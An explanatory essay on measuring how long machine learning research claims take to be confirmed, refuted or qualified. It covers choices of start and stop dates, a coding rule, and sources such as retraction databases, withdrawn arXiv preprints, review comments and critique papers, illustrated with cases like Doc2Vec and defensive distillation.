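# Measuring how long research claims take to be confirmed or refuted

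## Research claims and the delay before they are tested

The lag of a research claim is the time between its first publication and the day other researchers confirm, refute or narrow it. In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* described a way to protect image classifiers against deliberately altered pictures, and by November *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) had reported attacks that got past it. The lag was much longer for a claim about the inner workings of language models. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that one small component accounts for most of a model's ability to use what came earlier in a text. Almost three years later, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that a different component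 matters more when a model has to learn a task from a few worked examples.

### Defences and interpretability

A defence is a method meant to keep a model behaving safely when someone tries to make it fail. The usual threat to an image classifier is an adversarial example, a picture altered so slightly that a person still sees a car but the classifier labels it a cat. The counterpart for a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt written to elicit material that the developers trained the model to refuse.

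Researchers who propose a defence attack it with the methods they know and report how often the model withstands the attacks. People who might rely on the defence want to know whether it will hold against an attacker who has studied it, which is harder to determine. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concluded in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a defence must work against future attacks as well as existing ones. No finite set of experiments can establish that a defence will do so, although one attack that works reliably is enough to refute the claim.

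Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside a trained model. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, rather than from hand-written rules. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computation those weights carry out. The 2022 case belongs to this branch and concerned a component called the induction head. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that the model will continue with "Lovelace". To find out how much such a component contributes, researchers disable it (known as ablation) and measure what the model can no longer do.

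An older and simpler tool is the saliency map, which is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of several networks with random ones and drew the maps again. For one popular method, guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed, so they could not have been explaining anything the network had learned. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector would. A broken defence produces a picture that the classifier visibly gets wrong, but a mistaken explanation may produce nothing odd until somebody thinks of a test it could fail.

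### What counts as a claim

A claim is one checkable statement in a paper, which excludes statements too vague to test. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that machine learning conferences should give refutations their own track, recounts a complaint that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini made in 2020 about InstaHide, a method for training on private data. InstaHide's creators called it private without defining privacy. Carlini objected that nobody could write a paper breaking it, because an attack needs a definition to break. The lag for such a statement can't be measured, because no result could confirm or refute it.

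Most papers make several claims, and careful authors are more confident in some than in others. Olsson and colleagues included a table rating the evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. They rated each claim for three types of model: small models with only attention layers, small models that also have the other processing layers used in practical models, and large models. For the small attention-only models, they had strong causal evidence for both claims, because in-context learning dropped when they disabled the heads. For large models, they rated the evidence for "most of it" as medium and correlational, because it rested largely on the heads and the ability appearing at the same point in training. An experiment could therefore refute the boldest of these six claims, that induction heads contribute most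 of the ability in large models, without refuting the other five.

One claim in a paper can also hold up while another is refuted. In November 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed protecting a classifier by training it on the graded confidences of an earlier network instead of plain right-or-wrong labels. They reported that, on handwritten digits, an attack that had almost always succeeded now almost always failed. They also concluded more broadly that networks trained this way are more suitable for security-sensitive uses. Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner changed the attack slightly and found the protected network no more secure than an ordinary one. This refuted the broad conclusion, but they did not dispute the original measurement and explained why the unmodified attack had failed.

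The question of how long "the paper" lasted has no sensible answer in such a case. The organisers of a reproducibility challenge came to a similar view after eight editions. They write in *MLRC 2026*, a blog post for the NeurIPS conference, that a paper is never simply reproducible or not, and that the most useful studies they received engaged with specific claims.

### The fates of a claim

Five things can happen to a claim after publication.

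- **Confirmation:** independent evidence, beyond the authors' own experiments, shows that the claim holds.
- **Refutation:** public evidence shows that the claim is false as stated.
- **Qualification:** public evidence shows that the claim holds only more narrowly than the authors stated, or for a different reason.
- **Abandonment:** researchers stop using the claim and move on, without anybody publishing a test of it.
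- **No test:** the claim stays in circulation, and people may cite it and build on it, but nobody has checked it.

The security claim for defensive distillation was refuted outright, while the claim about induction heads was only qualified. Yin and Steinhardt traced most of the disagreement over induction heads to two different ways of measuring in-context learning, and induction heads still mattered on the measure the 2022 team had used.

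It is not always easy to tell whether a claim has been refuted or only qualified. Several papers, one of them in *Nature*, predicted that generative models would degrade quickly once developers trained them on the output of earlier models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, later experiments showed little or no degradation when the training data mixed real and synthetic material, whereas the original studies had assumed that each model learns only from its predecessor's output. Some of these researchers also ran the later experiments, so they are not neutral judges of how unrealistic that assumption was. But they accept that the assumption leads to the predicted collapse. The result has therefore been qualified, though someone who had read the papers as a forecast about the whole industry could fairly call the forecast refuted.

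Confirmation can be hard to spot because it may come as a by-product of other work. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues reported that deep networks can fit training images even when all the labels have been randomly shuffled. Two years later Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to test saliency maps. The networks fitted the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images, which independently supports the 2016 finding.

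Abandoned claims leave even less of a trace, because a research community does not stop believing something on a particular day. From outside, an abandoned claim looks much like an untested one that is rarely cited.

A refutation can need correcting too. The team that attacked the 2024 ensemble defence later found errors in its own experiments and revised its paper. The corrected version still concludes that the defence is not robust, but the first version had details wrong.

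### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means using a paper's own method, code or data to obtain its reported result again. Replication means testing the same claim with new data, new models or an independent design.

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method makes classifiers better at telling cats from dogs, and supports this with a score on one collection of photographs. A second team reproduces the result by running the paper's code on the same photographs and getting the same score. A third team replicates the claim by taking new photographs, designing its own comparison and again finding an improvement.

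Rerunning an experiment with the authors' materials catches different mistakes from repeating it with new photographs. A rerun will expose a mistyped number or a step that the authors forgot to describe, but not a flaw in the shared materials. If some of the test photographs had slipped into the training set, a second team rerunning the experiment would get the same inflated score as the authors. A third team using its own photographs would probably notice the problem. But if the third team finds no improvement, it has to work out whether the claim is false or whether its photographs were unusual in some way.

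Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* that a finding can be replicable but still invalid, because the same confounding influence may affect both the original experiment and the replication.

Researchers do not use these words consistently. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted the recent literature and found eight topics under the same few names, including the quality of data labels and the upkeep of old software. The hardest case to classify is a team that writes its own code from the paper's description and runs it on the original data. Raff and colleagues count this as replicability. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on an earlier programme at NeurIPS, calls it "robust" work, a third category. It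 is a reproduction by the definitions given above, because the team follows the paper's method. Two surveys can therefore publish different "reproducibility rates" for the same papers without either being wrong.

### How machine learning researchers publish

In machine learning, a claim usually becomes public before any referee has approved it. Authors post the complete paper as a preprint on an open server such as arXiv, which dates it. They then submit it to one of the large annual conferences, which matter more in this field than journals.

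The NeurIPS handbook (2026) describes the conference's review process. Authors submit their papers anonymously. A preprint with their names on it may already be online, but the conference tells reviewers not to look for it. Authors may respond to the reviewers' reports and include new results, but may not revise the paper during the response period. After accepting a paper, NeurIPS publishes its reviews and the discussion but keeps the reviewers anonymous.

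Peer review rarely involves running code or experiments. The handbook encourages but does not require authors to supply code, and it does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material, which is where the code goes. Reviewers also have only a few weeks, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that in their experience finding and demonstrating a deep flaw takes much longer. Acceptance therefore means that a few specialists read the paper and found it sound, which is not confirmation in the sense used here.

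Any testing happens afterwards and is done by volunteers. When the authors release their code, others can rerun the experiments or build an attack on the actual system. Critics may respond with a preprint, conference paper, blog post or social media thread. ICLR, another of the large conferences, also lets researchers post public comments beside a submission, although Schaeffer and colleagues think these comments get little attention and carry little weight.

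NeurIPS has recently made more room for such work. In 2026, authors could label a main-track submission "Negative Results", but the bar is high (NeurIPS, 2026), and one of the two model papers is a proof that several standards of fairness cannot all hold at once. A careful report that an experiment failed to replicate is a different kind of paper, and fits better in the reproducibility track that the conference added the same year. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites confirmations, partial replications and failed replications, provided the journal TMLR has already accepted the study. The track covers only claims published from 2025 onwards, so it excludes tests of a doubtful result from 2021. The organisers also acknowledge that the field rewards novelty, and that a reproduction study offers no new architecture or record-breaking result.

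### Why the length of the delay matters

While a claim goes unchecked, other people use it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a formula about "best-of-n" sampling, a procedure in which a language model writes several answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. The formula was supposed to give the exact distance between the picked answers and the model's ordinary ones. Other groups relied on it to study what happens when a system optimizes a score too hard. The formula later turned out to give only a loose upper limit. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had checked whether this changed the results of the studies built on it. The formula has been corrected, but the conclusions that depended on it are now untested, and there would be fewer of them if the correction had come sooner.

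*Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* argues that independent replications published soon after a finding would draw attention to false results and reduce their influence on later research. Its example is the behavioural sciences, where such replications are very rare.

The delay also affects how much the lack of a refutation tells us about a claim. The ensemble defence had no published refutation in September 2024, and neither did defensive distillation in the spring of 2016. A list of unbroken defences made at either time would have included one that was about to fail. The newest claims in any field will always look good on such a list, because critics have not had time to test them. A claim that has stood for three years has outlasted most of the risk if refutations in its field typically take a few months, but three years means little if they typically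 take five. Age alone is weak evidence in either case, since a claim can go ten years without being refuted because nobody tried to refute it.

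## Choosing when the clock starts and stops

Most machine learning papers have several possible start and end dates for measuring a lag. A claim may appear in a preprint, pass peer review months later and get public code later still. Objections to it may first appear in a forum post and reach a peer-reviewed paper only years later. Two people can therefore measure the lag for the same refutation correctly and publish figures that differ by years.

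### Start dates

A claim usually becomes public with the first preprint, and anyone can then read it and try to rebuild the method from its description. Acceptance comes some months later and means referees have endorsed the paper, so it is the natural start for a study of what peer review misses. The conference brings a larger audience. The release of code can matter more than acceptance or the conference, because some methods are hard to test from a description alone. However, some authors release their code late, informally or never.

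By default, a study should start the clock at the first preprint, because outsiders could not have tested the claim before then. Starting at the conference leaves the months of review out of every lag, and it produces a negative lag whenever a critic refutes a preprint before the conference.

### Stop dates

Correction has three stages: detection, when somebody finds the problem; disclosure, when they make it public; and uptake, when other researchers stop relying on the claim. Detection usually happens in private and has no recorded date unless the critic mentions one. Disclosure may happen several times, in places of very different standing.

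Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case in which a claim was publicly criticized only on social media. A May 2023 preprint introduced Sophia, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), and reported that it beat a widely used rival. In June 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan pointed out on Twitter that the comparison had used the wrong settings for the rival. Jordan later said that the research community would not value a paper about this, and never wrote one. The lag to the first public critique is thirteen months, but a study that counted only papers would list the claim as unchallenged.

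Even when a critic writes a paper, its publication date depends partly on the reviewers. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Andreas Kirsch had to argue hard with indifferent reviewers before the journal TMLR accepted one of his reproducibility studies. An acknowledgement by the original authors is strong evidence of an error, since they have little reason to admit a mistake they did not make, but its timing depends on their candour. Retraction dates make poor stop dates in this field because the large conferences cannot force authors to withdraw a paper. Disuse is the hardest event to put a date on, and the later discussion of uptake covers studies that try.

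Each pairing of a start with a stop measures something different:

| Start | Stop | What the lag measures |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint | Private discovery | How long the problem went unnoticed |
| First preprint | First public critique | How long readers had no warning at all |
| Acceptance | First public critique | How long an error stood after referees missed it |
| Code release | First public critique | How long critics took once they could run the method |
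| Conference | Peer-reviewed critique | How slowly the formal literature corrected itself |
| First public critique | Authors' acknowledgement | How long the authors took to concede |
| Acceptance | Retraction | How long the official record carried the paper unmarked |
| First public critique | Disuse | How long people went on relying on the claim after a warning |

All of these are calendar lags, which include the time when nobody was testing the claim. The effort lag counts only the hours of work or computation spent on the test itself. If a researcher spends two weeks on a test four years after publication, the calendar lag is four years and the effort lag is about eighty hours. When the calendar lag is long but the effort lag is short, this suggests a lack of interest or incentive to test the claim. A long effort lag means that the claim was hard to test.

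The history of word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into lists of numbers, probably belongs with the neglected claims. Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, report that the released code does not follow the steps described in the paper, and that nobody publicly documented the difference for six years. Many people studied the method during that time, but they worked from the code or direct translations of it. Nobody recorded how many hours it took to compare the paper with the code, and such records are usually missing when we try to measure effort lags. Raff did have data of this kind in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, which treats reproduction as something that takes time rather than as a property that a paper has or lacks. Raff and Farris call the data on implementation times imperfect.

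### Doc2Vec

*Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (Le and Mikolov, 2014) proposed Paragraph Vector, now better known as Doc2Vec, a method for turning a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until they help to predict the words of the text. A simple classifier can then use them to judge, for example, whether a film review is favourable. Le and Mikolov posted the preprint on 16 May 2014, and the paper appeared at the ICML conference in Beijing that year.

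Le and Mikolov claimed, among other things, that their method outperforms bag-of-words models, which record the words in a text but ignore their order. They reported an accuracy of 92.58% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 labelled examples for training and 25,000 for testing. This was the best result known at the time, but it was later questioned.

Seven months later Mikolov co-authored a paper that contradicted this figure. In *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues (2014) ran their own version of the method on the same reviews and got 90.6%. They said in a footnote that they could not reproduce the original accuracy. The gap amounts to roughly 500 of the test reviews, enough to change the ranking. A refined bag-of-words method, which counts runs of up to three words, scored 91.59% in their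 experiments, below Le and Mikolov's figure for Doc2Vec but above their own. They had used a simpler classifier than the original, but switching to the original type raised their accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points.

The remaining comments are scattered across the internet. Schaeffer and colleagues list a question about the problem on a statistics forum, which may be older than the footnote because they date it only to 2014. They also list a public statement from 2015 in which Mikolov said the results, which Le had produced, were not reproducible. In December 2015, Li, Liu and colleagues noted in *Learning Document Embeddings by Predicting N-grams for Sentiment Classification* that the results held only on unshuffled data. This was more damaging than another failed attempt would have been, because the order of the reviews in a file should not affect a sound measurement.

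In December 2015, Lau asked a mailing list whether anybody had formally compared two implementations of doc2vec (*Comparing Mikolov's doc2vec to gensim's doc2vec*, 2015). On about 5,000 tweets, he had got meaningful results from Mikolov's code and "pretty much garbage" from gensim, a software library. Mikolov had shared his unofficial code in a mailing-list thread, so a clock that starts at code release would have no obvious start date here. In July 2016, Lau and Baldwin published a systematic evaluation, *An Empirical Evaluation of doc2vec with Practical Insights into Document Embedding Generation*, which opens by acknowledging that others had struggled to reproduce the original results.

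Raff and Farris discussed Doc2Vec in an April 2022 paper, which they presented as a talk at an ICLR workshop that year. They published a conference version, *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility, Examples from Machine Learning*, in 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues credit them with bringing the scattered comments together. That is generous, at least to the 2022 version, which gives Doc2Vec one sentence and a footnote linking to the thread where Mikolov had shared his code.

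Counting from the preprint of 16 May 2014, the candidate stop dates give these lags:

| Stop event | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Failed reproduction by Mesnil and colleagues | 17 December 2014 | 7 months |
| Mikolov's public statement | 2015 | 7½ to 19½ months |
| Evaluation by Lau and Baldwin | July 2016 | 2 years 2 months |
| First version of Raff and Farris | April 2022 | 7 years 11 months |
| Conference version of Raff and Farris | 2023 | about 9 years |
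| Disuse | not reached by July 2025 | more than 11 years |

The lag is about one year if the clock stops at Mikolov's statement and about nine if it stops at the 2023 paper. The longer figure overstates how long the problem stayed hidden, since one of the two original authors had disclosed it within seven months and specialists were repeating it by the end of 2015. It better reflects the delay for a reader who looks only at published papers on reproducibility. Neither figure measures how long the field took to drop the IMDB result, which nobody could sensibly date. Other papers had cited Doc2Vec nearly 14,000 times by 2025, although many of those citations need not rely on it.

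Because of Mikolov's involvement, the December 2014 footnote is both an early public critique and an acknowledgement by an author, two events that usually give separate stop dates. Schaeffer and colleagues mention no similar statement from Le, so the clock would still be running in a study that required all the authors to concede.

### Hard cases

Doc2Vec is also an example of partial refutation. Lau and Baldwin found that the method performs robustly when trained on a large outside collection of text. But Le and Mikolov had written that the more elaborate of their two variants usually works well by itself, and Lau and Baldwin got better results from the simpler one. The basic idea held up, but the record result on IMDB did not, and the advice about variants needed changing. Kirsch also reached a mixed result in his TMLR study of "Deep learning on a data diet". He states in the title that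 the paper reproduces "overall", except for one of its measures. Each claim in these papers needs its own stop date, as with defensive distillation.

Authors sometimes revise a claim between versions of a preprint. Suppose they claim in the first version that a method eliminates an error, and in the third only that it reduces the error. If they made the change because of new evidence, the third version publicly qualifies the original claim, so the clock for that claim stops on the date of the third version. A new clock then starts for the weaker claim. Starting both clocks on the date of the latest version would leave out the period when readers had only the stronger claim. A change in wording that doesn't affect the meaning should not change the start or stop date.

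Critiques can also be revised. The attack on the 2024 ensemble defence kept its conclusion after correction, so the broad claim of robustness still counts as refuted in November 2024. Any detail that only the corrected experiments support should take the date of the revision. If the correction had overturned the conclusion, the claim would have become unsettled again, and the November date would have stayed in the record only as the date of a failed critique. The same applies to a critique that somebody else rebuts. A failed critique should stay in the record because people may have stopped using a sound method while it stood.

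A claim that is too vague to test, such as InstaHide's promise of privacy, should be kept separate from the untested claims, because listing it with them would make it look as if it had survived for years. A critic may supply a definition and show that the method fails to meet it, but this refutes the more precise claim, which the original paper may not have made.

### A coding rule

Two people who code the same paper will agree more often if they write down their evidence at each step. The following rule covers the cases above.

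1. Copy the sentence that states the claim, and note which version of the paper it comes from. If no possible result could contradict it, mark it "untestable" and stop.
2. Record the date of the first public version that contains the claim in that form.
3. Name the type of event: confirmation, failed reproduction, refutation, qualification, correction by the authors, retraction, or rebuttal of an earlier critique. Copy the critic's sentence that supports the choice.
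4. Grade the severity for that one claim. It is minor if a number changes but the conclusion stands, partial if the claim holds only more narrowly or for a different reason, and full if the claim is false as stated.
5. Give the earliest and the latest date on which the event could have become public. If the sources fix the day, the two are the same.

A failed reproduction is coded separately from a refutation because the second team may have missed a setting. It becomes a refutation when somebody explains the failure in a way that counts against the claim, or when so many competent attempts fail that a missed setting is no longer a plausible explanation. For the IMDB accuracy of Doc2Vec, the coder would record a failed reproduction dated no later than 17 December 2014. The coder would date the full refutation between 1 January and 31 December 2015, a range that covers Mikolov's statement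 and the explanation about unshuffled data.

The copied sentences let a second coder compare the claim with the critic's sentence and see whether they concern the same thing, which guards against a common misreading. In *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) had a language model judge whether papers had solved or refuted problems on two lists of open research questions. They then checked all 41 of its "solves" and "refutes" verdicts by hand, using titles and abstracts, and found 9 correct, 30 partly correct and 2 wrong. In nine cases the model took evidence that current methods fail at a task as proof that the task is impossible. In six others the paper settled only part of the question, and in four it refuted a rival explanation or an earlier result. Open problems differ somewhat from published claims, but a person skimming abstracts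 could easily make the same mistakes.

The date range in the last step matters most for short lags and for sources that give only a year. Another record accuracy on the IMDB reviews, 97.42%, dates from 2019. *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* (2022) disclosed an error in that result's evaluation on 26 May 2022. A coder who knows only the year of the original should enter the lag as a range, from two years five months to three years five months. Entering "three years" would discard uncertainty that the statistical methods for uncertain dates can use.

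## Finding refutations in a literature that rarely retracts

In many sciences, the easiest way to measure how long correction takes is to look at retractions. A journal that retracts a paper formally declares that nobody should rely on it, and databases record the date. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) used articles published between 1980 and 2014 in a wide range of fields, and found a median gap of two years between the year of publication and the year of retraction. This method is of little use in machine learning, because the large conferences have no routine way of retracting a paper whose claims turn out to be false.

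### What the conferences can do about a flawed paper

Schaeffer and colleagues trace the problem to the structure and transience of conferences. A journal can force a retraction or publish an erratum, a notice that corrects a mistake in an earlier paper. The largest machine learning conferences generally have no editorial board with the authority to remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way for authors or trusted outsiders to attach an erratum. Authors also have no duty to withdraw a flawed paper, for which Schaeffer and colleagues cite the 2025 NeurIPS guides for reviewers and chairs. Authors may withdraw voluntarily, but Schaeffer and colleagues call this culturally abnormal even when the authors admit the mistake. That claim is hard to check, and they warn that some of their observations rest on anecdote and personal experience.

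NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate a paper after publication and revoke its status for breaches of the code of conduct, which include content that is "not scientifically sound", such as machine-generated references. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that both NeurIPS and ICLR treat invented citations as grounds for rejection or retraction. According to the 2026 NeurIPS handbook, the conference can also revoke a paper's status if no author turns up to present it.

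But these penalties are for breaking rules, and researchers who make an honest mistake in an experiment have probably not broken any. If they want to correct the mistake, the handbook allows only minor changes, and only for a short period after the conference.

Some objections never reach a formal record. Keller Jordan's complaint that the rival in the Sophia comparison was badly tuned appeared only on Twitter, so a search of retraction notices, errata and critique papers would miss it. A study measuring lags in this field has to gather refutations from several kinds of record, each with its own gaps and bias in the dates.

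### Retraction databases

The non-profit Retraction Watch compiled the largest collection of retractions. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (Shepperd and Yousefi, 2023) examined the 2,816 computer science papers in the Retraction Watch database in May 2022. The median time from publication to retraction was 68 days, but the mean was 417 days and the longest case took about fifteen years.

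Mass retractions of conference papers probably explain much of the low median lag, so the ten-week figure doesn't show that computer scientists usually correct their errors that quickly. About 69% of the entries were conference papers or abstracts, and retractions spiked between 2009 and 2011, when the engineering society IEEE retracted papers from several conferences en masse. A single 2011 conference on e-business accounted for more than 1,200 retracted abstracts, though not all of them were in computer science. When a publisher decides that the reviewing for a whole event was suspect, that one decision adds hundreds of lags to the database.

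The reasons for retraction are a bigger difficulty. Fake peer review was a reason for retracting 20.3% of the computer science papers and randomly generated text for 14.3%, whereas problems with the results were a reason for 2.9% and problems with the analysis for 1.0%. (A paper can have more than one reason.) For 56% of the papers, compared with 26% in other disciplines, there was little or no public information about the reason, so a coder could not tell whether any claim had failed.

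Some researchers remove bulk retractions, as *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) did before analysing 6,188 retracted papers from all fields. This stops one conference from dominating the figures, but the remaining papers may still have been retracted for reasons unrelated to their claims.

*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (2026) covers 335 retracted journal articles about AI. The median time to retraction was 550 days, and the range was 41 to 2,762 days. The study excluded conference papers, which make up most of the relevant literature. More than four-fifths of the articles had appeared in special issues, and nearly half of the retractions were in 2023.

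Very few of these retractions had anything to do with a failed claim. The study lists the reasons in enough detail for a rough count:

| Stated reason | Articles |
|---|---|
| Compromised peer review, alone or with other problems | 157 |
| A generic list of possible problems that includes compromised review | 127 |
| Plagiarism, without compromised peer review | 32 |
| Falsified data | 4 |
| Statistical errors, or doubts about reliability and validity | 2 |
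| Other, such as copyright or authorship disputes | 12 |

The published categories add up to 334, one short of the total. Only the two articles in the fifth row clearly concern a claim that may be wrong. Adding every case of falsified or manipulated data or irregular images would bring the number to eight. The 550 days therefore mostly measure how long publishers took to discover and act on failures in their own reviewing. It would be wrong to quote the figure as the time it takes to refute a claim about AI.

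Even when a journal retracts a paper over a false claim, the retraction comes late, because somebody has to notice the problem and persuade the editors, who then have to investigate. The first public criticism may appear long before the retraction notice.

### Withdrawn preprints

Authors can withdraw a preprint from arXiv and add a comment explaining why, and the earlier versions stay accessible. In *WithdrarXiv*, Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected these comments for more than 14,000 papers withdrawn up to September 2024. They had GPT-4 sort the comments into ten categories and checked a sample of 1,620 by hand. The largest category, critical errors, had 6,018 cases and included faulty proofs, flawed experiments and wrong calculations. Another 3,143 papers were unfinished, 2,843 had been absorbed into another publication, and 136 were withdrawn for plagiarism.

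Failed claims are far more common among preprint withdrawals than among journal retractions, probably because different people make the decision. In Pesquisa FAPESP's *Retracted studies*, the information scientist Jodi Schneider points out that authors generally withdraw preprints themselves, while journal editors often retract papers without the authors' consent.

The 6,018 cases are only candidates for a study of refutations. About 11% of the identifiers in the whole dataset are further versions of the same paper, and many comments say only that the paper contains mistakes. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used a language model to pick out the comments that clearly specify the error, which left 2,190. They then checked these by hand and kept 1,225. The cases they removed included duplicate versions and a group of comments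 with an identical sentence about a sign error in equation 1, which seems to have been a template that arXiv once supplied.

They also removed errors that a reader could not have found in the manuscript, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. This suited their purpose of testing whether language models can find errors by reading papers. A study of lags in machine learning should include those cases, since a bug in the code can invalidate an experimental claim just as a wrong equation can. It should start from the 2,190 and make its own exclusions.

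Machine learning would still be a small part of the sample. Of the 1,225 papers, about half are in mathematics, 27% in physics and 19% in computer science as a whole. Rao and colleagues give withdrawal rates of 8.0% for differential geometry and 4.7% for combinatorics, but 1.3% for machine learning and 1.5% for computer vision. Machine learning papers may contain just as many errors but be withdrawn less often because the errors are easier to correct. An author whose method turns out to be less accurate than reported can post a new version with a lower number, while an author who can't close a gap in a proof may have no theorem left to publish.

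arXiv dates every version, so anyone can calculate the number of days from first posting to withdrawal. That interval measures how long authors took to concede an error. A critic may have pointed it out publicly long before, or the authors may have found it before anyone else noticed. The sample also leaves out every author who disagreed with the critics or preferred to say nothing. Occasionally a paper has more than one withdrawal date; for example, one in the dataset has withdrawal notices on its third and fifth versions. The first is the better stop date, with a note that the paper came back.

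Withdrawal comments often don't identify the evidence either. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined 26 mathematics papers withdrawn because someone else had already proved the result. Only 12 of the comments identified the earlier work. These withdrawals are not refutations, because the theorems are still true, so a study of lags should exclude them.

### Comments on review sites

PubPeer is a website where readers comment on published papers. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) combined PubPeer comments with retraction records for that field, and found reasons for concern in the comments on 6,491 papers, compared with 2,961 retracted papers. Comments therefore cover many papers that have not been retracted. But nobody has formally investigated most of these concerns, and some commenters only question whether a paper is reliable, so a coder has to read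 each comment and judge whether it contains evidence against a particular claim.

The nearest equivalent in machine learning is OpenReview, the platform where NeurIPS and ICLR review submissions. ICLR's public comments date from the review period, so an error found two years later is unlikely to appear there.

A coder who records only a conference's decision on a paper can miss objections to it. Schaeffer and colleagues recount that Schaeffer posted a comment on an ICLR 2025 submission, accusing its authors of suppressing contradictory evidence. The area chair, who oversees the reviewers, rejected the paper but was overruled, and the conference then selected it as a "Spotlight", an honour. This account comes from one side of the dispute.

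Referees' reports are another source, with a different bias. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but when a paper is rejected, its authors have two weeks to decide whether to release the reviews. A rejected paper's preprint may therefore stay online with no sign that a referee found a fatal flaw in it. For accepted papers, a referee's objection becomes public some time after it was written. The stop date for disclosure is the day the reviews appeared. The date of the review itself, where the platform shows it, is a rare record of when someone detected the problem.

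### Critique papers

A paper devoted to criticism is usually the best evidence that a claim is false, because it sets out the experiments or the argument in full. Some are easy to find because they name their target in the title, as *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* does. Others, such as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, don't, and the surest way to find them is to go through the papers that cite the original, of which Doc2Vec, for example, has nearly 14,000.

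A search also can't rely on the critique being well known. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a reply in the online journal *Distill* to a famous paper on adversarial examples. The reply has 2% as many citations as the original paper.

Critique papers miss objections that nobody thinks worth writing up, and they appear late because critics need time to run experiments and write. Using the date of peer-reviewed publication lengthens the delay. A single critique can also cover many claims. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated more than 16 prominent publications on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Some were six years old, but this critique gives them all the same date, regardless of when their weaknesses first became apparent.

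Changes in where critics can publish also affect the count. The reproducibility track that NeurIPS opened in 2026 should make failed replications easier to find, but recent refutations may then seem more common than older ones simply because they are more visible.

### Blog posts, social media and code repositories

Informal posts often give the earliest public date, and sometimes the only one, but no independent expert has checked them. Schaeffer and colleagues add that these posts have no permanent archive and that a debate on social media can depend on how many followers somebody has. Prominence also affects the sample, because a search will find a complaint by a well-known researcher more easily than the same complaint by a student. Authors can also edit a blog post without saying so. The date at the top may then be older than the argument, so a coder should look for an archived copy.

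Users of published code can report faults as "issues", public notes attached to the project's repository. Issues can reveal bugs, missing settings and failed attempts to reproduce the reported numbers that may never appear in a paper. They don't help if no code was released, and they help little if the code works as described but the experiment was badly designed. An issue about released code can only be filed after the release, so a lag counted from the preprint includes any wait for the code.

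Most issues also fall short of a refutation. Under the coding rule given earlier, a user who reports getting lower accuracy than the paper did has documented a failed reproduction. If the authors reply that they have found a bug, the reply is an acknowledgement with an exact date, though the coder still has to check whether the bug changes the conclusion. Critics may later cite an issue as evidence in a paper, and the issue may then supply the first public date for an objection that otherwise seems to begin with that paper.

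### Automatic searches

No person can read every paper, thread and issue that might bear on a few hundred claims, so researchers may want to use a language model. One risk is that a system may use "refute" to mean something other than showing that a claim is false. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that instructs a model to decide whether a candidate paper "can refute" another paper's contributions, meaning that similar work already existed. Anyone who used its output to date refutations would be collecting disputes about who did the work first.

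Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's October 2026 work on lists of open research problems came closer to what a lag study needs. On the AI list, their model returned 32 verdicts of "refutes". They checked these by hand and judged 8 correct, 23 partly correct and 1 wrong. Even a correct verdict meant only that the paper contradicted some claim in the problem's description. None of the "refutes" verdicts on either list showed that the answer to an open problem was no.

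They attribute part of this to the descriptions, most of which pose a question without asserting anything definite, so a paper often has no claim to contradict. Five of the eight correct verdicts were on the minority of problems whose descriptions named the claim being examined. This is mildly encouraging for studies of lags, which start from a sentence copied from the original paper, but five cases are too few to show how much such sentences would improve a model's accuracy.

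The model's stated confidence was not much use for filtering verdicts, averaging 0.73 for the correct ones on the AI list and 0.6 for the partly correct ones. One of the two authors did the hand check with a model's help, so the check was not independent.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru could not say how many real solutions or refutations the model had missed. Nobody has a list of settled problems to test it against, and the model read at most eight papers per problem. Missed refutations are arguably worse than false alarms for measuring lags, because a person can discard a false alarm after reading the paper, but a claim whose refutation the search missed is recorded as unrefuted.

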